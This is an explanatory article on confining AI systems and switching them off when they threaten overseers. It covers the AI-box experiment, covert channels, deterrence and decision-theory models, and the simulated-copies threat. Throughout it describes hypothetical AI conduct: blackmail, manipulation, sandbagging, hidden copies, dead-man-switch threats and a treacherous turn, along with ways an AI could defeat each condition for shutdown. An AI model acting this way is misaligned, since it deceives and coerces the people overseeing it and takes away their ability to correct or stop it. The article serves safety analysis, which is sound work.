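# Shutdown and disconnection as a response to threats from a confined AI

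## What it means to confine an AI and to switch it off

Confining an AI means running it so that it can affect the world only through a few monitored channels, such as a text terminal. Writers on AI safety often call this arrangement a box. Most plans for a box include a way to shut the system down, that is, to stop it from running. If the AI proves dangerous, or begins to threaten or manipulate the people monitoring it, they switch it off. Without a way to do this, a hostile system would keep running and talking to them. Shutdown also relies on confinement, since an unconfined system may act on the world before anyone switches it off.

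Supporters of confinement typically argue that developers could keep a dangerous AI in sealed hardware and unplug it if it misbehaved. Critics reply that the AI would persuade someone to release it, or would act before anyone could unplug it.

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, wrote a web page on what he called the AI-Box experiment. It opens with a dialogue about whether a confined AI could talk its way out. The first speaker proposes sealed hardware with a single channel to the original programmers, who would keep the AI inside until they were convinced it was safe. The second replies that this might hold an AI less intelligent than a person, but that a far more intelligent one would persuade the programmers to let it out, and that more hardware security would not help because "Humans are not secure." The first speaker still thinks a person can always say no, whatever the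 AI says. They agree to test this by role-play, as Yudkowsky and two volunteers had done that year.

Neither speaker mentions switching the AI off, but a later article does. *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, gives two replies to the common objection "Can't we just switch it off?" An AI capable of working out that it should avoid shutdown could also work out that it should do so in secret, or it might convince the people in charge to leave it on. The second reply resembles Yudkowsky's, but switching an AI off requires a person to act in time, while keeping it confined only requires them to keep refusing to let it out.

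The overseer is the person who talks to the confined AI and can release it or stop it. (Role-players call this person the "gatekeeper".) The AI can influence the overseer only through its messages, and three kinds of message are easy to confuse. A threat is a statement that the AI will cause harm unless the overseer does what it wants: "Connect me to the network by noon, or I will publish the patients' records." A warning is a statement that harm will follow from something the AI does not cause: "The dam above the town will fail this week unless engineers lower the water." Manipulation is changing the overseer's decision through deceit or emotional pressure, with or without a threat. For example, an AI that invents a dying child whom only a released AI could cure is manipulating the overseer without threatening anyone.

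One message can belong under two of these headings. A threat that the AI cannot carry out is also deceptive, and therefore manipulative. An AI can also phrase a threat as a warning ("something terrible will happen at that hospital if I stay in here"), which leaves the overseer to guess who would be responsible. The guess matters because switching off the AI won't prevent harm that has another cause. An overseer who stops the system at every mention of harm will also lose the true warnings.

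### Four kinds of stop

"Switching it off" can mean several different acts, and knowing how a model is stored and run helps to tell them apart. A present-day AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. The weights are stored in ordinary files. To run the model, a computer loads them into working memory, which also holds the model's current task and unfinished computation.

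| Kind of stop | What it ends | What it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Computation, for the time being | Working memory and files; the system can resume where it stopped |
| Disconnecting | Traffic with networks and people | The running system, which can go on computing |
| Powering off | Computation, and the contents of working memory | Stored files, including the weights, from which anyone who holds them can restart the system |
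| Erasing | The stored files that the operator can reach | Copies elsewhere, and the knowledge needed to train a similar system |

Pausing and powering off are both forms of shutdown, but disconnection is not, because the system may still be running. Cutting the network cable gives the operator time but does not stop anything inside the machine. Deleting a system's files from a disk does not by itself halt a program that the computer has already loaded, so an operator who wants to get rid of the system has to stop it as well as erase it. A kill switch is any prepared means of rapid shutdown or disconnection, and the name alone does not indicate which one it performs.

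Pausing an AI preserves evidence of what it was doing, and an operator who pauses it by mistake loses little, so pausing is an easier decision than erasing. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had promised more drastic steps in its safety policy. It would halt training or even delete weights if it could not meet certain safety and security standards. But no kind of stop can recall a message that has already left the AI's confinement or undo the AI's influence on someone it has already persuaded.

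### How the proposal developed

In a radio talk in May 1951, Alan Turing said that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He did not discuss whether cutting the power would work.

The study of confinement began in computer security. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives private data to a program that belongs to someone else. The customer wants the program to do its work without passing anything back to its owner. Lampson listed ways the program could leak the data anyway. It can write a file for the owner to collect, send a message, or encode a few bits in the bill. It can also vary how heavily it loads the machine, so that a second program can read the changes in performance as a signal. Any effect on performance,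 however small, will carry information if the program uses a suitable code. Lampson called a route like this a covert channel, meaning one that was not intended to carry information.

Lampson observed that a program would be confined if it could call no other program at all, but he judged this rule "quite impractical" because even routine operating system services can leak information. He proposed instead that a trusted supervisor program control what the confined program puts into each channel, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding spurious activity. A less demanding option was to accept some leakage and limit how much information the covert channels can carry.

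Two of Lampson's observations apply directly to AI. A program that leaks information generally leaves no sign of having done so, unlike one that does its job badly, which produces wrong outputs. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. But the AI case is harder than his in one respect. Lampson's program can safely send information only to its caller, and the danger is that it will leak information to an accomplice outside. The caller of a boxed AI is its overseer, and the AI can win the overseer over as an accomplice even if it has none outside.

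Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued against confining a superhuman AI in 1993. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only limited data access to their masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could surely devise helpful advice that would incidentally lead to freedom. The ratio is only an illustration, but a difference in speed would affect shutdown as well as persuasion, because at a million to one, a minute's hesitation by the masters gives the prisoner nearly two years.

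In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers examined an ideal form of confinement, which he called a leakproof singularity. Developers would create AI inside a simulated world from which nothing can escape, study it there, and give it access to the real world only if it proved benign. Chalmers concluded that this is impossible or at least pointless, because an AI that nobody can observe is useless, and observing it lets information out. An AI far more intelligent than humans that understood human psychology could then work out what to show its observers to get them to release it. Developers would therefore have to keep information from getting in as well as out, so they could not talk to the AI or give it human texts to read. Chalmers still recommended virtual worlds for early systems, as almost certainly safer than AI with a physical body. For systems that turned out badly, he suggested isolation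 or a slower clock speed. He thought switching off the whole simulation might be out of the question, because it would amount to genocide if the systems inside were conscious.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) considered a more modest design, the Oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. They reviewed various methods of controlling one and found considerable challenges even for this design. Part of the difficulty is that people ask an oracle questions because they intend to use the answers, so an oracle with aims of its own can pursue those aims through its answers.

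Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) separates methods that limit what an AI can do, such as boxes, from methods that shape what it is trying to do. Bostrom treated the limits as at best a supplement to giving the AI safe goals, a view many researchers still hold. For one of the limits he discussed, developers would build several oracles that differ slightly in code and information, and show people an answer only when all of them agree. He expected this to reduce the risk of manipulation only a little.

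People still disagree about whether a superintelligence could be contained. In the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* (2026), Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said there was plenty of evidence that a superintelligence, if one arrived, "can be contained and it can be driven". Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to the usual practice of releasing a system, finding its faults and then repairing them. He said this is fine while the systems are much less intelligent than people, but not if companies keep making them more intelligent. The arguments have changed less than the conditions in which AI is developed. One panellist recalled hearing for years that nobody would be foolish enough to put a dangerous AI on the internet. Developers now routinely connect their models to it, after training them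 on vast amounts of human writing that Chalmers's leakproof world would have kept out. The strict box of the early literature is therefore a favourable case for shutdown, and difficulties that arise even there will usually be worse outside it.

### Four conditions for a reliable shutdown

Shutdown works as a safeguard if, when an AI becomes dangerous, someone notices the danger, someone able to stop the system decides to do so in time, the stop takes effect, and no serious harm continues afterwards.

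Any of these conditions can fail while the rest hold. The overseer may not notice the danger, as with Lampson's silent leaks or what Hastings-Woodhouse calls sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests and so hides what it can do. An overseer who sees the danger clearly may still put off the decision, out of doubt or pity, or because the system is doing valuable work. The switch may be broken, the AI may have disabled it, or a copy of the AI may be running on a machine that the switch does not control. The condition about the aftermath is the easiest to forget. Even if an overseer cuts the power a minute after reading a threat, the harm will go ahead if the AI has already talked a technician into starting a harmful program on another computer.

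Because the safeguard needs all four conditions, its overall chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(noticed) × P(decision in time, given notice) × P(stop works, given notice and decision) × P(no serious harm afterwards, given the other three)

If each of the four factors is 90%, the safeguard works about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656) and fails about one time in three. The 90% is only illustrative, since nobody has measured the four factors. For the safeguard to work 90% of the time, each factor has to be about 97.4%, and for 99% each has to be about 99.75%. The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so if the overseer acts in time only half the time, the safeguard works at most half the time, even with flawless monitoring and a perfect switch. These figures are for a single dangerous episode. At 66% each, the chance of coming safely through two is about 43%.

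This reasoning assumes a danger that does not adapt to safeguards, such as a fire. An engineer can test the alarm, the evacuation and the sprinklers separately and rely on the results. An AI that has reason to keep running might adapt to all four conditions, and undermining one often helps it undermine the next. Hiding its preparations makes the overseer less likely to notice them and leaves less time to decide after noticing. If it persuades the overseer to wait an hour, it can use that hour to place a copy elsewhere, which makes the stop less likely to work and harm more likely to follow. If it lowers only the chance of a timely decision, from 90% to 70%, the chance that all four conditions hold falls from 66% to 51%. If it lowers all four chances to 70%, the combined chance falls to 24%.

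Links between the failures do not by themselves make the safeguard less likely to work overall. If nine AI systems in ten are too weak to defeat any of the four conditions, and the tenth can defeat them all, then each condition holds 90% of the time across the ten. The whole safeguard also works 90% of the time, well above the 66% expected if the conditions failed independently. But it never works against the tenth system, and the developer could not learn this from any number of successful trials on the other nine.

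## Which threats end when the system is switched off

Whether a shutdown ends a threat depends mainly on where the threatened harm would happen. An AI that threatens to ruin the files on its own computer can do so only while that computer is running. But if the AI has already placed a harmful program on someone else's computer, that program may still work after the AI is shut down, and in the worst case it is set to run when the AI stops.

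| Where the harm would happen | Example | Effect of a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the machine | The AI will scramble the research data it is working on | Prevents whatever the AI has not yet done |
| Outside, through something already arranged | A program on another computer will publish patients' records | Prevents the harm if the program waits for an order from the AI; comes too late if the program is already acting; sets it off if the program acts when the AI falls silent |
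| Through information the overseer would pass on | The AI will hide a fault in the next design it hands over | Prevents new messages; comes too late for designs already in use |
| Later, if the AI ever gets free | The AI will ruin the overseer once it is out | Prevents the harm for as long as nobody runs the system or a copy of it |

Threats to things inside the machine are the easiest to end. Backups greatly weaken these threats, except threats to simulated people.

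Shutting down an AI can make matters worse when people already use something it designed. Suppose an AI wrote the control software for a town's water pumps and now says that the pumps will fail within a month unless the overseer releases it. This is a threat rather than a warning because the AI planted the fault, and it may be the only one that can locate the fault. Erasing the AI would remove what may be the quickest route to a repair. Pausing it, or powering it off and keeping its files, also stops it from communicating but leaves engineers something to examine.

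A threat of revenge after a future escape is weak for a different reason. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Schelling studied threats to do something the threatener would rather not do, such as calling a costly strike over a few cents. Once such a threat has failed, it no longer serves a purpose, and the threatener has no reason to carry it out without an earlier commitment. An AI that escaped years later would gain little by punishing an overseer who had refused it, unless it had bound itself to do so or wanted a reputation for keeping its word.

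### Harm outside the box

If an AI threatens harm in the outside world and its confinement holds, it cannot carry out the threat. If it can carry out the threat, confinement has already failed, and switching off one machine may not be enough. Neither case favours releasing the AI. In the first, release would give it a power to do harm that it lacked, and in the second, release would give more power to an AI that has just used its existing power for extortion.

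A well-confined AI can still bluff, and the overseer may be unable to tell a bluff from a real threat. The overseer can often decide to pause the AI without knowing which it is, because pausing loses some working time if the threat is a bluff and prevents the harm if the threat is real and the outside program waits for the AI's orders. The uncertainty matters more afterwards, because investigators have to search for a possible leak even if the threat was probably a bluff.

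The dilemma assumes that confinement is either intact or broken, but confinement can also fail partially. Lampson's covert channels carry a few bits at a time, so an AI might smuggle out a short program that can wipe a database while its own weights, which are vastly larger, stay inside. Shutting down the main system would then still remove most of the danger. A partial leak would also explain why an AI that can do harm outside still has to ask for its release.

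A threat that takes effect when the AI stops sending signals is harder to deal with. Suppose the AI says that a program on an outside server will publish the patients' records unless it receives a fresh code every day. Pausing, powering off or disconnecting the AI would interrupt the codes, so any of them might trigger publication. Schelling used the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance" to describe similar manoeuvres among people. The doctrine recognises that two parties may lose the ability to prevent an accident at different times. A driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop leaves the last chance to the other driver, who has to give way. The AI has likewise left the overseer with the last chance to prevent the harm.

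The overseer can still learn something from the dilemma here, because the codes can reach an outside server only through a gap in the confinement. If the traffic logs show nothing that could carry a daily code, the AI is probably bluffing, although a covert channel might not show up in them. But the overseer can no longer rely on the dilemma for assurance that stopping the system is harmless.

There are still reasons to shut the AI down. Leaving it running does not remove the outside program, which will act at the next power cut unless someone finds it first. An overseer who gives in also lets the AI keep running for as long as it claims that such a program exists. A delay makes sense if investigators have a good chance of finding the program soon and can limit what the AI does in the meantime. If they don't have a good chance of finding it soon, waiting mostly gives the AI more time.

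### Shutdown as a deterrent

The prospect of a shutdown may also keep an AI from making threats in the first place. A small model shows when. Suppose the AI values release at R, continued running at V and being shut down at zero. If it stays quiet, it keeps V. If it makes a threat, the overseer complies with chance p, shuts it down with chance s, and otherwise ignores the threat and leaves it running. Threatening is then worth pR + (1 − p − s)V, which is more than V when

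p(R − V) > sV

The left side is the AI's expected gain from a threat, and the right side is its expected loss. With R = 10, V = 1 and s = 0.8, a threat is worth making once p exceeds about 9% (0.8 ÷ 9 = 0.089). At these values, the prospect of shutdown deters the AI only if the overseer is at least nine times as likely to shut it down as to comply.

An overseer who already shuts the system down four times in five has little room to do so more often, but the chance of compliance can fall to zero if the overseer has no means of releasing the AI. Schelling mentions trucks that carry the sign "Alarm and lock system not subject to the driver's control." The sign protects the driver because a robber gains nothing by threatening someone who cannot open the lock. A laboratory could likewise give its overseers a stop button but no way to let the AI out. The AI would then have to get its threat to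 someone who can release it.

If the operators have already scheduled a shutdown, the AI has nothing left to lose and V is zero. The right side of the inequality is then also zero, so any chance of compliance makes a threat worthwhile. Some experiments on blackmail by language models put the model in a similar position by letting it learn that its operators are about to replace it.

In *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, a paper about deterrence between states, the economist Roger Myerson (2018) says that the deterrent value of a punishment is proportional to the chance that it follows a provocation minus the chance that it comes anyway. In the model, if the AI has a chance q of being shut down even when it stays quiet, the condition becomes p(R − V) > (s − q)V. With q at 50% and the other values unchanged, a threat is worthwhile for the AI once p passes about 3%.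 An overseer who wants shutdown to deter threats therefore has to convince the AI both that a threat will bring a shutdown and that good behaviour will not. A developer that regularly retires its models will find it hard to promise the second.

### Switching off at the first threat

In the model, the overseer does best by never complying and always shutting the system down, provided that the AI knows this. Yudkowsky gave the same answer in an online discussion of a boxed AI that threatens to torture simulated copies of its overseer, writing that he always presses the "Reset" button and so "I will never find myself in such a situation." An AI that knew him well enough to simulate him would know that a threat would only get it switched off, so it would have no reason to make one.

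This relies on the AI predicting the overseer correctly. If it misjudges and makes the threat anyway, the overseer has to decide whether to follow the rule now that it has failed to deter. Decision theorists disagree about whether following through is rational. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a case called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish information, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the victim can stop it. The blackmailer runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. A victim who weighs only the consequences of the choice in front of her will pay, since $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this and runs the program against her, but would not run it against a victim who would refuse.

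The argument survives a small amount of error. If the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, against $1,000 for a policy of paying. The two policies break even at an error rate of 0.1%. At 0.11% refusing costs $1,100, and the theory that Yudkowsky and Soares defend would recommend paying. (Their paper gives the figure as 0.011%, apparently a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110.)

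The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers such refusals insane. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines someone who can escape ruin with a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer, and who will certainly never face a similar situation again. He argues that this person should obviously pay, because not being blackmailed is no longer an option. To get the benefits of refusing, he proposes changing what people care about. Under the standard theory of rational choice, someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse to pay, and blackmailers who know this will choose other targets.

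The dispute matters less to an overseer than it appears to, since both sides can see the advantage of being known in advance to refuse threats. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) point out that even under causal decision theory, the standard view they criticise, an agent whose source code is about to be stolen should pay for the chance to bind itself to refuse. A laboratory can bind itself with equipment and staff rules, so that following through does not depend on what one person finds rational at the time.

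The stakes also differ from those in the usual examples, where giving in does little harm and the threatened harm is large. Releasing a dangerous AI could easily do more harm than anything it can threaten from inside a box, and in that case refusing is the right choice under every theory in the dispute. The theories differ again when the AI asks for something small, such as another hour of running or access to a single web page, so a shrewd AI would start with requests like these.

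*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests an alternative to refusing all threats, meant for AI agents that act for someone else and might face threats from a rival. The owner gives the agent a surrogate goal, so the agent cares about preventing some harmless event as much as preventing a real harm. For example, it responds to a threat to burn $100 just as it would to a threat to spend $100 on advertisements attacking its owner. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, and if the agent refuses, the owner is unharmed.

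The researchers tried several methods on 101 scenarios. Additional training worked much better than a simple instruction, as did a procedure in which the model translated the harmless threat into an ordinary one before answering. The approach would be of little use to the overseer of a boxed AI, because it is designed to leave the agent as likely to give in as before, and giving in to a boxed AI means releasing it.

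### If the AI commits itself first

An AI could respond to the overseer's fixed rule by committing to make its threat and carry it out whatever the overseer has resolved to do. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) discusses one way to do this, in which the AI publicly changes its own goals so that others believe its threats. The AI could also protect itself from blackmail this way, by giving itself a strong aversion to giving in.

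Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes a race in which each party wants to commit itself before it learns what the other has committed to. Both therefore have reason to commit early, when they know little, and may end up with incompatible commitments that are disastrous for everyone, like two drivers in a game of chicken who have both thrown away their steering wheels. Kokotajlo expects AIs to find it easier than people do to make devastating commitments, since an AI can alter its code, and to make those commitments credible.

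*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed in April 2025 that each party should avoid simulating the other until it has made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but now thinks the scheme might at least keep a small conflict between commitments from growing into a disaster.

An AI's commitment may not influence the overseer at all. The overseer has to believe in it, which might require checking it, for instance by studying code that the AI offers as proof. But an overseer who would be better off if the AI could not commit itself has no reason to check. The AI might claim that it has also committed itself to punish anyone who refuses to check, but the overseer has no more reason to believe this claim than the first, and can decline to check it too.

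Schelling observed that a threat has to reach its target, so destroying the communication channel may deter it, even if the reason for doing so is obvious. But this works only before the threatener has committed to the threat. After that, Schelling wrote, it does no good to be "out of town, when the messenger arrives with the committed threat." An overseer therefore has more reason to restrict the AI's messages from the beginning than to refuse to read them once a threat seems likely.

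The overseer has two advantages in such a race. A laboratory can announce its rule before it trains the AI, so the rule is in place before the AI can consider making a threat. Confinement also greatly reduces what the overseer loses if both sides keep their commitments. When the AI threatens outside harm that it cannot bring about, the overseer loses a computer system and the AI loses its chance to act. An AI that commits first is mainly a danger when its confinement has already been breached.

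### The AI that makes no threat

To enforce a rule of shutting down at the first threat, overseers need to know what counts as a threat. Schelling thought that a credible penalty has to be tied to visible acts and leave as little room for discretion as possible, because otherwise both sides will look for a way out when it must be enforced. Myerson sees a danger in exact wording, because no finite description covers every case and an adversary may find an unexpected way to keep to the letter of a condition while doing just as much damage.

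A boxed AI can phrase its threat as a warning if the overseer counts only sentences of the form "do this or I will do that" as threats. If the overseer judges each case separately, the AI can argue about whether what it said was a threat.

The rule has a more serious limit that better wording cannot fix, which is that it removes systems that threaten openly and leaves those that stay quiet. Bostrom described the most dangerous kind of quiet system in a passage of *Superintelligence* reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. In what he called a treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak, and increasingly so as it gets smarter, then pursues its own goals without warning once it is strong enough. Such an AI has no use for threats, because a threat would get it switched off while it is weak and it can take what it wants once it is strong.

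The deterrence model gives the same result. An AI that expects good behaviour to earn its release places a high value on continuing to run. If R = 10 and the AI puts its chance of release at 30%, V is at least 3. With s = 0.8, a threat would then be worthwhile only if p exceeded 34%. That is impossible, because the overseer shuts the system down 80% of the time and so can comply at most 20% of the time. Shutdown therefore strongly deters this AI from making threats and gives it a strong reason to keep waiting.

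Other cases fall outside the model. Bostrom suggests that an AI might not mind being terminated if it expects its programmers to build a successor with similar goals. It might even malfunction in a reassuring way so that the engineers who examine the failure trust their next system more. Or an AI might have nothing to hide at first. Bostrom imagines one that tries to make its sponsor happy by giving helpful answers and earning money, until it becomes intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Earlier tests could not have uncovered this plan because the AI had not yet formed it.

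Shutting down the systems that make threats still lowers the share of hostile systems among those left running. If 20 of 100 confined systems are hostile and overseers shut down 15 of them for making threats, 5 hostile systems remain among 85, or about 6% instead of 20%. But if the hostile systems know that threats lead to shutdown, all 20 may stay quiet. The share then remains 20%, and the overseers could easily mistake the absence of threats for evidence of safety. The rule can deter threats only if the systems know about it, but the more threats it deters, the fewer hostile systems reveal themselves.

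Overseers can also act on signs that come before an open threat. Schelling suggested that a man who would kick a dog should face a modest punishment for each step he takes towards it. An overseer could similarly pause an AI whenever it probes the network or asks who holds the release key. A pause does little harm, so the overseer can tolerate some false alarms. But this works only if the AI takes visible steps while it is still weak enough to stop. The AI in Bostrom's account may only need to give good answers until someone lets it out.

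## The threat to torture simulated copies of the overseer

Switching off an AI normally ends a threat to do harm inside its own machine. A threat against simulated people may be an exception, because the overseer may be unable to rule out being one of them. Stuart Armstrong described such a threat in a 2010 thought experiment, "The AI in a box boxes you". Yudkowsky replied that he always presses "Reset".

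An overseer called Dave is about to leave after a brief conversation with a boxed AI, which has failed to persuade him to release it. The AI then threatens to create several million perfect conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years unless he lets it out. Dave might not care what happens to other people, but the AI adds that it will start every copy in the situation he was in five minutes ago, replicate his experiences since then, and begin the torture only if the copy refuses to release it. Each copy will therefore remember Dave's life, believe he is at the terminal, and read the same threat. The AI ends by asking, "How certain are you, Dave, that you're really outside the box right now?"

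If Dave is a copy, the AI is threatening him rather than a stranger, and he cannot release it or stop it.

### Why unplugging may not be enough

Unplugging the machine seems to solve the problem completely. The AI cannot see Dave reach for the plug, and it has only said that it *will* create the copies. If he cuts the power now, it cannot create them.

Pulling the plug works if Dave is the original. But the threat's future tense does not show that he is, since every copy reads the same words. If he is a copy, he pulls only a simulated plug, so the real machine keeps running and the AI treats this as a refusal.

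The outcome also depends on when the AI makes the copies. It might wait until the original has refused and then replay the last five minutes to the copies from its records. An overseer who cuts the power at the moment he refuses leaves no time for a replay. Accurate copies would act the same way, so an overseer who reliably does this can infer that he is not in a replay. But the AI might have predicted the whole conversation and run the copies in advance. They may then have refused, and suffered for it, before the real overseer read the threat. Yudkowsky acknowledged this possibility, and his reason for pressing "Reset" is to deter the threat, not to rescue copies.

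A prompt shutdown still helps copies running at the same time as the original. To fit a thousand years of torture into one minute, the AI would have to run the copies more than 500 million times faster than real time. At Vinge's ratio of a million to one, cutting the power after a minute would limit the torture to about two years.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

The philosopher Adam Elga had discussed a similar threat six years earlier, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. It has created a duplicate of him in a replica of his base, and the duplicate's experiences match his at every moment. If the duplicate does not surrender within ten minutes, the force will torture him. Evil knows that the force never sends false messages. Elga concludes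 that Evil should be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Evil, and so should surrender to avoid the risk of torture. (Here surrender saves the Earth, which makes the conclusion easier to accept than in Dave's case.)

Dr. Evil is unsure of a self-locating belief, a belief about which person, or which copy of a person, one is. Under Elga's principle of indifference, someone in this position should divide his credence, or degree of belief, equally among all the people in his world whose experiences he cannot distinguish from his own. The principle applies only within a single world. Elga calls it absurd to give a world in which you are a brain in a vat the same credence as the ordinary world just because the two would feel the same. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) points out, in discussing a related puzzle, that the principle alone does not justify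 equal credences across different outcomes of a coin toss. For Dave, the principle implies that he is almost certainly a copy if a million copies exist, but not that the copies are likely to exist.

To show that the split should be equal, Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a sleeping man called Al, and he and the duplicate wake with indistinguishable experiences. During the night the researchers also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. They duplicate Al whichever way it lands, so his credence in heads should still be 10% when he wakes. It should stay at 10% if he then learns that he is Al.

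The controversial step concerns what he should think if he learns instead that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga considers a variant in which the researchers put the duplicate into a coma before morning if the coin lands heads, and Al if it lands tails. Whoever wakes is in this position. Elga argues that the man has neither gained nor lost information about the toss, so his credence in heads should still be 10%.

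An equal split follows. If *a* is the man's credence that he is Al, he gives 0.1*a* to "heads, and I am Al" and 0.9(1 − *a*) to "tails, and I am the duplicate". For heads to have 10% of the total,

0.1*a* ÷ [0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)] = 0.1

and this holds only if *a* is one half.

Al might object that he remembers being Al. Elga replies that the duplicate has the same memories and that Al knew this would happen. If the memories were good enough evidence, whoever woke up in the coma case could announce with relief that he was Al and had avoided the coma, even if he was the duplicate.

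### Is the argument circular?

In *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022) argue that the coma step assumes what Elga wants to prove. The man who wakes is no longer certain who he is, and he has learned that his identity depends on the toss. Suppose he would otherwise have been 90% confident of being Al. He then gives heads a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and tails a weight of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Because the weights are equal, his credence in heads should rise from 10% to 50%. It stays at 10% only if he started with equal credence in each identity. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo still find equal credence reasonable when there is no reason to favour either identity. They agree that Evil should surrender, provided he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans.

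Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects the coma step for another reason. He distinguishes risk, where we have good reason to assign a particular probability, from uncertainty, where we do not. In his example, Mack rolls a die to choose which of six horses to bet on, and Jane, who knows nothing about horses, hears that he has won. She now knows that if the die landed on two, horse two won the race. Her credence that the die landed on two, which had been one in six, becomes as vague as her opinion about whether horse two won. In the same way, Al's credence about the coin becomes as vague as his opinion about who he is. Weatherson suggests that Al hold a range of credences about the coin, which might be as wide as 0 to 1, and the same range for being the duplicate.

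Weatherson also shows that indifference leads to paradox when there are infinitely many duplicates. Each has to give zero probability to every serial number she might have, although she certainly has one of them. This matters little for a boxed AI, whose computer can run only finitely many copies. The distinction between risk and uncertainty matters more. If Dave's probability of being a copy is the whole range from 0 to 1, he has no single figure to calculate with, so he can't dismiss the threat as improbable and the AI can't argue that he is probably a copy.

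Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that no division of credence between Evil and his duplicate is rationally compelling. Each has physical facts about him, but no physical process assigns "me" to one or the other, so the credence has no fact to reflect. In a bet, the credence only expresses the bettor's goals. Someone who wants as many people as possible in his position to win should bet on being a copy, while someone who cares only whether the original wins should bet on being the original. If Adlam is right, Dave needs to know his goals before he can answer the AI's question.

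### From a small doubt to a large one

Dr. Evil knows that his duplicate exists, while Dave has only the AI's word that it has copied him. Suppose an outsider with Dave's knowledge of the AI would put the chance that it has made a million copies of him at 1 in 1,000. The probability that Dave himself is a copy then depends on whether a world with more observers like him gets extra weight.

Armstrong (2011) sets out the two main assumptions in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. Under the self-sampling assumption, Dave keeps the outsider's probability for each possible world and treats himself as a random pick from the relevant observers in that world. Under the self-indication assumption, he treats himself as a random pick from all possible observers, so a world with a million and one people in his position gets a million and one times the weight.

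| | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the world without copies | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Weight of the world with a million copies | 0.001 | 0.001 × 1,000,001 ≈ 1,000 |
| Chance that Dave is a copy | about 0.1% | about 99.9% |

If Dave's credence that *N* copies exist is *p*, his chance of being a copy is *pN* ÷ (*N* + 1) under self-sampling and *pN* ÷ (1 + *pN*) under self-indication. The self-sampling figure never exceeds *p*, but the self-indication figure passes 50% once *N* is greater than 1 ÷ *p*, so the AI could overcome Dave's doubts by naming a larger number. If he gives the AI a one-in-a-billion chance of telling the truth, self-indication puts his chance of being a copy at 0.1% for a million copies and 99.9% for a trillion. He can avoid this only if his credence falls at least as fast as the claimed number rises.

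Bostrom used a similar case to argue against the self-indication assumption. In it, a "presumptuous philosopher" is nearly certain that the universe is the larger of two possible sizes, only because a larger universe would contain more observers, and keeps betting on that size even when strong experimental evidence is against it.

Self-sampling has its own difficulty because Dave must decide which observers are relevant. The 0.1% figure assumes that he compares himself only with people reading this threat. Suppose he instead treats himself as a random pick from the roughly eight billion people alive, plus any copies. Without copies, the chance that such a pick would be reading the threat is one in eight billion. With a million copies, it is about one in eight thousand, a million times higher. His chance of being a copy is then about 99.9% under self-sampling too. Armstrong notes that widening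 the group generally moves the results of self-sampling towards those of self-indication.

### Three ways to decide

Armstrong proposes to avoid this dispute by asking what to do instead of what to believe. In his main example, researchers toss a fair coin and wake a woman called Sleeping Beauty once if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and erase her memory in between. Each time she wakes, she can buy a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she wants the largest total winnings, she should pay up to about 67p, because after tails she will buy two winning tickets. If she cares about the average across her wakings, she should pay up to 50p. Self-indication and self-sampling, respectively, would give the same prices, but she can work them out from just the 50% chance of tails, her goals, and the knowledge that she will choose the same way every time.

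Dave's decision also depends on whom he cares about. If he cares only about himself, he still needs to estimate how likely he is to be a copy. If the chance is 0.1%, he should give in only if the torture would be about 1,000 times as bad for him as the AI's release. If it is 99.9%, he should refuse only if the release would be about 1,000 times as bad for him as the torture, which is hard to believe when the torture lasts a thousand years. Switching the AI off is an excellent choice if he is the original, but no better than any other refusal if he is a copy. Armstrong adds that selfishness is ambiguous here, because a person might value one particular body, or might value whoever has his psychology when only one such person exists. These two kinds of selfishness lead to different bets.

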